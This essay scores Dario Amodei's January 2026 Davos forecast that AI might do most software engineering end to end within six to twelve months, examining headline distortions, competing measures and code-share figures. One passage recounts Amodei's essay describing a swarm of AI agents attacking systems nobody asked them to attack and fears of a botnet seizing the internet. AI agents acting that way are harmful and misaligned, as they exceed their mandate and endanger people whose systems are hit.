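# Scoring Amodei's January 2026 forecast that AI would do software engineers' work within six to twelve months

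## What Amodei said at Davos

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Dario Amodei forecast that AI might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. That work includes designing, writing, testing, reviewing, releasing and maintaining computer programs. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and sells a widely used tool for programming with them, so he knew more about the subject than most people and also had a commercial interest in it.

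Amodei spoke in a half-hour public conversation titled "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated, and the other speaker was Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei says "I think, I don't know", and then that "we might be" six to twelve months from the point at which "the model is doing most, maybe all" of the work of software engineers, or "SWEs", from "end to end". The Forum made its transcript with speech-recognition software and warns of errors, but a second transcript, in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), has the same wording for this passage.

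Amodei hedged the forecast heavily. He said he thinks it might happen but doesn't know, gave no probability, and put the later date twice as far off as the earlier one. It seems fairer to treat the forecast as his best guess at the time than to read "might" so strictly that nothing could refute it, which would make the forecast worth very little. He committed himself to "most", with "maybe all" as an outside chance. The most demanding phrase is "end to end", which among engineers means going from a stated need to working, maintained software with no human doing the steps in between. He didn't say at Davos how anyone would measure this, although elsewhere he has separated five measures that run from AI writing 90% of code to a 90% fall in the demand for engineers.

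### Why software came up

Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by a prediction he had made in a conversation in Paris the year before, that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human could do, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. She did not ask about software engineers. He replied that he didn't expect the date to be far off, and explained how he thought it would happen. AI companies would build models that were good at programming and AI research, then use them to build the next generation faster, creating a loop in which each generation speeds up the one after it. Programming comes first in the loop because AI models are themselves software, and much of AI research consists of writing and running code.

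Amodei offered his own staff as evidence that this first link was already forming. He said some engineers at Anthropic tell him, "I don't write any code anymore. I just let the model write the code." They edit the model's output and do "the things around it". He gave the forecast immediately afterwards, so the six to twelve months were the time he thought a model might need to take over most of that remaining work.

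He was less definite about the later links. He said AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, because chips still have to be manufactured and new models take time to train. He could easily imagine the whole process taking a few years but found it hard to imagine it taking longer, and he guessed that it would go faster than people expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei later wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that legislators set speed limits to prevent the loop from closing fully. These statements are some evidence for the first link, but they don't amount to a claim that models now do an engineer's whole job.

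Hassabis did not dispute the six to twelve months. He kept to his own estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, and agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than most work, partly because people can check the output. A programmer can test a model's code by running it, while a chemist may have to make a compound in a laboratory to find out whether the model was right. Because computers can test code, developers can train a model on huge numbers of programming problems with automatic marking, and a model at work can run its own code and try again if it fails.

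Hassabis also thought that finding the right question in science is much harder than answering it, and that AI systems still lacked that ability. Software engineers face a similar problem. Their job includes a good deal of deciding what a program should do, and while tests can check whether the program meets its specification, they can't settle whether the specification is right.

### What a software engineer does in a week

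If customers of an online shop complain that their refunds arrive late, an engineer first has to find out what "late" means, which may take a morning of conversations with the support and finance teams. She then reads the existing code, which may run to millions of lines written by dozens of other people, until she finds the part that handles refunds. She decides on a change, perhaps after arguing with a colleague about whether to patch the old system or replace it. Then she writes the new code, along with tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.

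Next she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the change, looks for mistakes, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. The change is then merged, or accepted into the main codebase, from which the company builds its product. Somebody releases the new version to customers and watches for errors. A week later she may be back at the same code because refunds in foreign currencies have stopped working. In the same week she has probably reviewed several pull requests from other people, sat in planning meetings and perhaps been on call at night in case the site went down.

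Writing code is only one part of the job, and it is hard to say how large a part. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Will Take Over Coding in 12 Months*, an article about an earlier Amodei forecast, cited engineers on Reddit who said coding took about half of their time or more. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, and the proportion surely differs between new and senior engineers. But if half is roughly right, a model could write all of a company's code and still leave much of the engineers' work undone.

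The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call this division the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, build it, and deliver the result to those who will depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses the middle layer while the outer two resist automation, and that better models alone will not change this. They disagree with Amodei here, because "end to end" covers all three layers. If they are right about the outer layers, the full version of his forecast fails however good models become at programming. The weaker version, "most", could still hold, depending on how much of the job one assigns to the middle layer.

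The technology behind the forecast is the coding agent, an AI model that can read a codebase, edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Older programming assistants suggested the next line or two of code for a person to accept. Someone using an agent can describe the refund problem, leave the agent to work, and come back to a finished pull request. In his introduction to the podcast of the Davos session, Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, explained "closing the loop" as the step from a system that only produces an answer to one that acts, observes what happened and adapts. That describes a coding agent quite well, but Amodei means a larger loop, in which such agents help to build their own successors.

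Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was an extreme case of what Amodei had described. Nine days after the Davos session, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months, and that he had submitted 22 pull requests on one day and 27 on another, all written by Claude. An engineer working by hand might submit one or two a day. The comparison is rough because a pull request can change one word or ten thousand lines, and the count doesn't show who decided that the 49 changes were worth making. Amodei said in January that people at Anthropic were still doing the things around the code.

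### How the headlines changed the claim

Amodei had talked about what a model would do, but within a day much of the press was writing about what would happen to engineers. Small (2026) opened *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* by saying that Amodei believed they "may soon be an extinct species". Haider (2026) replaced Small's "could" with "will" in *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*, and the same headline credited Amodei himself with the line about not writing any code, which he had attributed to his engineers. Two days later, Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be*, reported him as saying that engineers were six to twelve months "from being obsolete". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* extended the forecast to the whole profession.

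Coverage also dropped Amodei's hedges. Rahul M (2026) put the headline *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* in quotation marks, although Amodei never said "everything". A post on the social network X omitted "most, maybe" and quoted him as predicting "models doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end". Haider's article included this misquotation, as did Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore*, under a headline saying that AI was about to "eat the entire profession". Several of these articles were more accurate further down. Small, for example, quoted "most, maybe all" correctly, but then applied Amodei's doubts about chips and training time to the automation of engineers' work, when he had raised them about the loop.

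At least one outlet erred in the other direction. Storyboard18's *AI could take over most coding tasks within a year* (2026) reduced the forecast to coding, the part of the job where AI was already furthest along. Nolan's article summarised the claim accurately.

The headlines had some basis. If a model does all of an engineer's work, an employer may ask whether it still needs the engineer, and Amodei said in the same session that he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior level and later at the intermediate one. Anthropic researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. A smaller junior share does not by itself mean fewer engineers.

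But Amodei gave jobs a separate, slower timetable. He stood by an earlier warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years, and acknowledged that this seemed at odds with his view that AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two. He explained that employment lags behind what the technology can do because replacing people takes time and workers adapt, as they did when most farming jobs disappeared. Counting the engineers who still have jobs would therefore test a claim that he carefully separated from the Davos forecast. Scoring the forecast by the share of code that AI writes would be too lenient, for the same reason that Storyboard18's version was.

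### The dates

Counted from 20 January 2026, Amodei's window of six to twelve months runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. As of 6 December 2026, it has been open for 139 days and has 45 left. Models would have been ahead of his estimate if they had reached the mark before the window opened, and will be behind it only if they have not done so by 20 January.

When Amodei spoke, the strongest publicly available Claude model was Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were smaller and less capable. In December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A study of Opus 4.5 or an older model can therefore provide a baseline for the forecast, but it can't show how the forecast turned out.

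The claim doesn't include a date, so it sounds new whenever someone repeats it. A month after Davos, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Will Match Software Engineers Within a Year* (2026), an article labeled "AI-Generated", presented the forecast as a "recent statement" and extended it to all of an engineer's tasks. A reader who believed the statement was recent would have moved the deadline to late February 2027. People were posting the claim as news again in September 2026, when the same mistake would have moved the deadline as far as September 2027.

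Amodei did use the phrase "6–12 months" that September, which may have added to the confusion, but he was writing about AI attacks on computer systems. His essay on pacing the frontier discusses a swarm of AI agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His wording on programming has been more modest since Davos. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had come to write "most of the code at major AI companies", a statement about code that sets no deadline. There is no sign that the September posts are based on a second forecast about engineers. The Davos forecast still falls due on 20 January 2027.

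## What would count as the forecast coming true

In February 2026, a few weeks after Davos, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was "already almost there for software engineering" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Patel asked him by what metric. He said the share of code that AI writes would be a poor one, because compilers, which translate engineers' code into instructions a computer can run, already "write all the lines of software". Patel wanted to know how much more engineers could now produce.

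Amodei agreed. He said people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about code, and he laid out a spectrum of five measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| 90% of code | Models write nine of every ten lines of new code |
| 100% of code | Models write every line, and nobody writes code by hand |
| 90% of end-to-end tasks | Models complete nine of every ten engineering tasks, including jobs such as compiling, setting up clusters of computers, testing features and writing memos |
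| 100% of today's tasks | Models complete every task that engineers do now |
| 90% less demand for engineers | Employers want only a tenth as many engineers |

Amodei covered these in a few sentences, so the definitions involve some interpretation. For example, he didn't say whether he would measure the fall in demand by jobs, vacancies or pay.

### How the measures come apart

Amodei called AI writing 90% of code "a very weak criterion" and said that going from 90% to 100% makes a big difference to productivity. The last tenth may be the hardest code in the product, and an engineer who writes it must also understand the code around it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly argues that models could write 90% of a company's code while its engineers become less than twice as productive.

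Models can also write all the code without finishing 90% of the tasks. Munis (2026) reported in *It's going to be painful for a lot of people* that Boris Cherny of Claude Code still checked what Claude wrote for him. Claude was writing 100% of his code, but he was still doing part of each task.

If models complete 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% can still require a whole team. For example, a model might handle every routine change, while people take over when the site goes down for a reason nobody has seen before. The company would then still need engineers who know the system well, even if it rarely calls on them.

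Finally, models could do everything engineers do today without much reducing the demand for engineers. Amodei expects demand to fall by 90% eventually, but he said engineers would first find "new higher-level things" to do, such as managing the models. He told Patel that he had described the same progression for farming in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Compilers are a closer precedent than farming, because they took over writing machine instructions and the people who had done that work went on to write more ambitious programs.

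The five measures won't necessarily be met in order, though. Models could finish 90% of tasks from start to finish while people write the code for the other 10% by hand, which would meet the measure for 90% of tasks but not the one for 100% of code. Employers could also cut engineering jobs before AI can do the work, because they expect that it will.

The Davos forecast was about tasks. "Most" normally means more than half, so the lower end of "most, maybe all" is easier to reach than 90% of end-to-end tasks. The upper end means 100% of today's tasks. Fortune (2026) reported only the upper end, writing that Amodei said models would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

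Amodei also gave Patel a longer timetable than he had given at Davos. He said he thought AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", barring disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. Counted from February 2026, that range starts in February 2027, just after the Davos window closes, and ends in February 2028. The two statements are compatible if he meant that models would do most of the work by January 2027 and all of it a year or so later. He may also have been speaking loosely both times. Either way, the interview suggests he thought AI was less likely than not to do all of the work by 20 January 2027.

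### Why a share of code is not a share of the job

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. If AI writes 90% of the code and replaces 90% of those hours, it does 10.8 hours of her work, or 27% of her week. Even if she spends half her week on code, as some engineers say they do, the figure is 45%. AI could therefore write 90% of a company's code without doing "most" of its engineers' work.

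Her gain in speed is also smaller than the headline number. If using the model took none of her time, she would finish a week's work in 29.2 hours and be about 37% faster. If she spends four hours a week instructing the model and checking its code, she needs 33.2 hours and is about 20% faster. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle known as Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned. He guessed in the interview that coding models were giving a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His estimate wasn't about one engineer's week, so its similarity to this example is a coincidence. It is still modest for a company where some engineers had already stopped writing code.

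### The ambiguous words

**"The model"** could mean one that anyone can buy or one that only its developer has. If a model did nearly all of its developer's engineering in December 2026 but wasn't released until April 2027, Amodei would have been right, but outsiders might not find out until after the deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which tries to make a related Anthropic forecast testable, raises the same problem. It seems right to count internal models, because Amodei was explaining how AI companies would use their own models to build the next ones.

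He also said "the model" in the singular, but companies can have several agents work together. If one copy writes a change, another reviews it and a third tests it, the result should count even if no copy could have managed alone. The forecast is about how much of the work people still do, and human engineers also check one another's work.

**"Is doing"** suggests that models must actually do the work, not just be able to. A bank might forbid AI agents from releasing code to customers, so that an engineer has to carry out the last steps of fixing late refunds by hand even though a model could do the whole job. The bank would then be evidence for the forecast as a claim about capability and against it as a claim about deployment. Amodei treats these as separate curves, with adoption following capability after a delay. In his example, a large company that sells food takes many months longer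 than a startup to adopt Claude Code, because lawyers and security staff have to approve the purchase. Patel suspects that people often blame slow adoption when the models can't do the work.

A single AI company is a fair place to test the Davos forecast, because Amodei had just been describing Anthropic's own engineers when he made it. It is also a convenient place, since a company that builds a model has few obstacles to using it, and how it uses the model is a reasonable guide to what the model can do. Amodei's earlier forecast about 90% of code is more open to dispute on this point. He told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, a post on a community site, objects that he made the original claim about coding in general and narrowed it to Anthropic afterwards.

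Whether a model does "most" of the work depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Suppose a team completes 80 small fixes that would take a person half an hour each and 20 larger changes that would take eight hours each. A model that could do all the small fixes but none of the larger changes would do 80% of the tasks, which make up 20% of the hours.

A model could also do most of the hours of work but very few of the tasks, for example by finishing one large, easily checked job that might have taken people months and then failing at 50 short, vague requests. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, models do surprisingly well on very large jobs when the results are easy to check, because they can write tests and keep improving the program until it passes. The same article estimates that the length of task models can handle is two or three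 times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies than on the test tasks of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A random sample of real work is therefore a better basis for judging "most" than a showcase, which will tend to make models look more capable than they are.

Weighting tasks by their value would probably come closest to what an employer cares about, but nobody records the value of, for example, talking a colleague out of a bad redesign. The hours a task would take a skilled person are easier to estimate and harder to inflate with trivial fixes.

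**"What SWEs do"** changes as the models improve. An engineer who spent her days writing, testing and reviewing code in January 2026 might now spend them instructing ten agents and reading their reports. Models would then do nearly everything on her old list of tasks. But if her new tasks count too, she still does a full week of software engineering, and nobody could say that models do "all" of the work while any engineer had something to do. The job title can't settle the question, because people could keep doing the same work under another name. Munis reported that Cherny thought the title might disappear by the end of 2026. Amodei's phrase "today's SWE tasks" suggests fixing the list on the day he spoke.

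The list also needs an outer limit. Patel argued that Amodei's own job as an engineer included writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei replied that such memos were part of running the company, but that design documents were part of software engineering. By that distinction, deciding whether to patch or replace the refund system is an engineer's work, while deciding whether to offer refunds is part of running the company. Many decisions fall in between, such as how long a refund can take before it counts as late.

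"End to end" doesn't specify how much a person may do at the start and finish of a task. Somebody has to set the goal, but that is also true for human engineers, so a manager who tells a model to fix late refunds hasn't done its engineering. Approval is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer spends 20 minutes reading each change before she accepts it. If she almost never finds anything wrong, she is just giving permission. But if she catches a serious mistake in one change out of five, she is doing the code review, and the model hasn't worked end to end. At Davos, Amodei quoted engineers who said they edited the model's code, so most of that editing has to stop for the forecast to come true.

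The later steps are easy to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the technology executive Aaron Levie, who thinks chief executives are especially prone to overrating AI because they can quickly build a prototype with it but don't see the 90% of the work needed to turn that into a finished product.

A model can also succeed at most steps of a long job and still often fail to finish it. Suppose a job has five steps: understanding the request, designing a change, writing it, testing it and releasing it. If a model completes each step unaided 90% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes the whole job about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To finish 90% of jobs, it would need to succeed about 98% of the time at each step. If it succeeded less than about 87% of the time at each step, it would fail at more jobs than it finished.

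Real failures are rarely independent. The model would finish 90% of all jobs if it failed on the same difficult ones at every step, but only 50% if each failure fell on a different job. An agent that runs its own tests can also repair earlier mistakes, which raises its chances of finishing. But a high success rate on separate steps is weak evidence that a model can do the whole job.

### Who has published a verdict

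Verdicts on the Davos forecast are scarce, and no established news outlet seems to have published one by early December 2026. The nearest thing is a February table in Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*, which lists the forecast as "Most SWE work replaced" and marks it "Too early" and 30% realized. "Too early" is reasonable, since the forecast window would not open for another five months, but "replaced" could refer to either the work or the workers.

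The 4 September issue of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 forecasts, but not the Davos forecast. The site marks Amodei's earlier forecast, that AI would write 90% of code, as "Missed". We can infer little about the Davos forecast from that grade, because the earlier forecast had a different deadline and used a much weaker measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's June essay comes close to a verdict, but they mainly asked whether AI causes mass layoffs, so their answer is about demand for engineers. Their evidence on layoffs doesn't show what share of engineers' tasks models do.

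A question on Manifold, a website where people bet on forecasts, is much stricter. *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* concerns a different forecast, from a scenario called *AI 2027*. It resolves to "yes" only if an agent could take over all of any developer's technical work, from designing the architecture to monitoring live systems. It could resolve to "no" even if models did most of an ordinary engineer's job.

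### How to score "might"

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster states a probability p that something will happen. The outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is (p − outcome)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Amodei's "might" could plausibly stand for any of these probabilities:

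| Probability (p) | Score if the forecast comes true | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Under this rule, a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q and states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

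Without a stated probability, nobody can fully apply the rule. Scorers can decide whether the event happened, but not how well Amodei judged its chances. If the Davos forecast fails, a defender can say that "might" meant 30% and give him a respectable score of 0.09, while a critic can say it meant 80% and give him 0.64.

Amodei has given probabilities for a related forecast. He told Patel that he was 90% sure of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that his hunch of one to three years was "more like a 50/50 thing". Redwood Research also assumed a probability of about 50% when it examined Anthropic's forecast of that kind of AI by early 2027. That may be a fair reading of "might" too, but a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the score is informative only when compared with another forecaster's. Redwood Research put the chance of Anthropic's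 forecast coming true at around 6%, which would score 0.88 if it did and 0.004 if it didn't.

Stating a probability doesn't help much if the event is vague. In August, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra scored ten forecasts she had made in January, each with a probability of about 80% or 20%. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems earned perfect marks, so that forecast scores 0.04. She had also given AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August AI agents had proved new results, but people doubted that the agents could explain them well enough to write the paper. Her score is 0.64 if those results count and 0.04 if they don't. Amodei's forecast is also vague, and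 it doesn't give a probability.

### Three tests

The tests below fix the meaning of each ambiguous word in advance. Each test covers the tasks that software engineers did in January 2026 and has a deadline of 20 January 2027.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Any model or team of agents, released or not | Any model or team of agents, released or not | Models that any company can buy |
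| Is doing | In daily work at one leading AI company or more | In daily work at one leading AI company or more | In daily work across the software industry |
| Most, maybe all | More than half of the tasks, by number or by hours | More than half of the hours the tasks would take skilled people | Practically all of the hours |
| End to end | People set the goals, then review and correct the work | People set the goals and give final approval, but rarely have to correct anything | People only set the goals |

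The middle test is closest to what Amodei said, because he was talking about AI companies and committed only to "most". The loose test relies on a generous reading of "end to end". The strict test corresponds to "maybe all", so the forecast could fail it without being wrong.

Cotra has suggested two thresholds that may help judge whether a company is near the strict standard. In January she used the point at which firing all the human staff would slow an AI company by 25% or less. She now prefers "parity", the point at which the leading AI company would be better off firing its human technical staff than giving up its AI agents. Parity is less useful here because a company could reach it while still depending heavily on its engineers, if losing the agents would hurt even more.

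## Amodei's earlier forecasts and the share of code written by AI

On 10 March 2025, ten months before Davos, Amodei made a similar forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, quotes him describing a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The window for the 90% forecast therefore ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025, and the twelve months ended on 10 March 2026.

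He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to code that other people had written, and judge whether a design was secure. He called these tasks "little islands" and thought people would become more productive as long as some of them remained, but he expected AI to take over all of them eventually. He didn't say when, though his Davos forecast more or less gives a date.

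IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed a day later. According to Fortune (2025), he told an audience at the SXSW festival that AI would write more like 20–30% of code.

### Whose code he meant

Nothing in the passage limits the forecast to Anthropic. Amodei was answering a question about jobs in general, and he added that the same thing would happen in every industry. If the forecast covered the whole software industry, it failed by a wide margin. In September 2025, reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that made it into finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough guide at best, but even doubled, both numbers would fall short of 90%. ITPro, a trade publication, reached the same verdict in *Anthropic CEO Dario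 Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere*.

Amodei has defended a narrower version of the forecast. In September 2025 he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly, a weaker claim that several news articles left out.

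Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, checked the claim later that month. He compared Amodei's public statements and spoke privately to Anthropic employees, so his answer is an informed estimate rather than a count of the code. It covers lines merged into Anthropic's codebases for work that its employees do or might have done. It excludes synthetic training data, code that models produce during training, and probably one-off scripts that are never merged.

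By this definition, Greenblatt estimated AI's share of code at around 50% across Anthropic and about 90% on a minority of teams. If he included all code that was at all useful, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. So the forecast was wrong even for Anthropic under what he considered the ordinary meaning of the words, but it might have been right under a very broad one.

Greenblatt then estimated how wrong the forecast was. The middle of Amodei's range was 4.5 months, and Greenblatt inferred that Amodei had been about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months. A 65% forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Greenblatt used a logarithmic score instead, under which a forecaster wins one bit from a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the rival did. He guessed that he would have won a little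 over one bit from Amodei. If Amodei gave a miss a 35% chance, Greenblatt would have given it a little over 70%. He had predicted a miss but hadn't published odds, so this is a judgment in hindsight.

Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to 15 months after Amodei made it. The delay bothered him less than Amodei's claim that the forecast had come true on time. He concluded that people shouldn't trust Amodei's offhand statements much, even on simple questions of fact, and he asked Anthropic to publish the share of code written by AI in a formal document that explained what the figure included.

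### Anthropic's numbers in 2026

Anthropic's staff gave several less formal figures first. According to Nolan, Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% and said that Claude Code was writing about 90% of its own code.

Mike Krieger, who was Anthropic's chief product officer in 2025, reportedly said in February 2026 that the share was "effectively 100%" for most of the company's products. The source is a Claude-generated summary, so the wording is less certain than in a transcript. According to the same summary, Krieger guessed in June 2025 that Claude Code was writing "95-plus" percent of its own code, but said he would have to ask Cherny. Cherny's estimate around that time was near 80%. The spokesperson's figure seven months later was still lower than Krieger's guess, which supports Greenblatt's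 advice about offhand statements.

Anthropic eventually published a figure and defined what it counted. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. According to a footnote, this is lower than the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders had been quoting because their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude and that were merged to production, meaning the code that runs the company's products and systems.

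The footnote gives two reasons to think the published figure is too low. Anthropic's tracing system misses some of the code Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't trace to Claude include some that ordinary software generated automatically and no person wrote.

One company could honestly report all of these numbers. In an invented example, it merges 100,000 lines in a week, traces 82,000 of them to Claude, and fails to trace another 8,000 that Claude wrote. Conventional tools generate 7,000 lines, and people type the remaining 3,000.

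- The traced share is 82%.
- Claude's true share of the lines that either it or a person wrote is 90,000 out of 93,000, or 97%.
- If Claude also writes 100,000 lines of scripts that nobody merges, its share rises to 190,000 out of 193,000, or 98%.

An executive's "pretty much 100%" and a footnote's "more than 80%" could therefore both be right. But Anthropic hasn't said how large the gaps are, so outsiders can't tell how close these figures are to the real ones. Greenblatt's 50% doesn't contradict either figure, because it dates from October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

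Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Cherny was saying that Claude Code wrote 100% of its own code and that he hadn't written a line by hand in about eight months. He also said that some of Anthropic's biggest customers were heading the same way, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

### Other companies and public code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers approve the code counted in this figure. Google, one of the largest AI developers in the world, was still short of the 90% Amodei had forecast 13 months earlier.

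The figures for other companies are older or narrower. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. For OpenAI, Nolan quoted only one researcher, who posts as Roon and said AI wrote 100% of their own code, which is weak evidence about the whole company.

Independent measurements are much lower, partly because they are older. A study in the journal *Science* in January 2026 estimated that AI had written 29% of the Python functions that American developers published on GitHub. The share was lower in other countries. Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code* gives the sample as more than 30 million changes by 160,000 developers. Since the study came out in January, its data can't reflect the models released in 2026. It is a baseline for the period before Davos, when the share of public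 code written by AI was far below 90%.

| Whose code | AI's share | Date | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Microsoft | About 30% | April 2025 | Code that AI generated, not further defined |
| One OpenAI researcher | 100% | January 2026 | That person's own code |
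| People in a survey by Sonar | 42% on average | 2025 | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by their own estimate |
| US developers on GitHub | 29% | Published January 2026 | Python functions that researchers judged AI to have written |

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. "Significantly assisted" is a broad category, because an engineer who accepts a few suggestions while writing a function might count the whole function. Reading the table as a ranking, or averaging its rows into a figure for the industry, would be a mistake. EconoTimes concluded that no one has yet measured the industry-wide share.

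### Why the share misleads

Even a carefully defined share is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. Code now takes so little effort to produce that people ask for a lot of code they would once have done without. An engineer can have a model build a small web page to view the results of an experiment, then delete it an hour later. If the page counts, AI's share goes up, although the engineer would never have spent a day building it by hand.

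John Gruber made this point about the whole world's code in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published a year after Amodei's forecast. He thought AI probably was generating at least 90% of new lines, though he had saved the forecast expecting to laugh at it. His reason was that people were using AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. He suspected people might be writing about as many lines themselves as a year earlier. He offered no data, but if he was right, the forecast came close to being literally true without AI having taken over 90% of programmers' old work.

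Anthropic's own numbers allow a rough check of this idea. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the old daily total. If Claude wrote 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 times the old total. Some of the remainder is automatically generated, and many engineers say they have stopped typing code, so people are probably writing far less than these figures. But the share alone can't establish that, because with eight times the output it could rise from almost nothing to 87.5% while every engineer kept writing as much as before.

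Models can also use more lines than a person would for the same job. Nolan cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that models tend to overcomplicate code and leave behind dead code, which no longer does anything. Suppose a model and an engineer each write 50 functions, with the model using 300 lines per function and the engineer 100. The model has done half the work but written 75% of the lines. The *Science* study avoids this problem by counting functions.

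Counting lines can understate an engineer's contribution when her edits are small. If a model writes 200 lines of the refund system and an engineer corrects five of them, AI's share is still 97.5%. But those five corrections may stop the shop from paying some customers twice, and finding the errors may have taken her all afternoon.

Some evidence suggests that the share of code written by AI is only loosely connected to productivity. In the *Science* study, AI wrote 29% of functions in American code but raised output by only 3.6%, with the gains going to experienced developers. Greenblatt noted in late 2025 that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40%, although AI was probably writing most of the code they merged. He also suspected that they were using Claude as much as possible to learn about it and test it, which would raise the share without increasing output much.

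One reader of Greenblatt's post was unconvinced, arguing that if engineers take responsibility for the quality of what they merge, a company where AI writes 90% of merged code should be getting at least four times as much done. That would follow if engineers did little besides write code and if the extra code were as valuable as the old. But writing code takes up perhaps half of an engineer's week, and code that works can still have little value.

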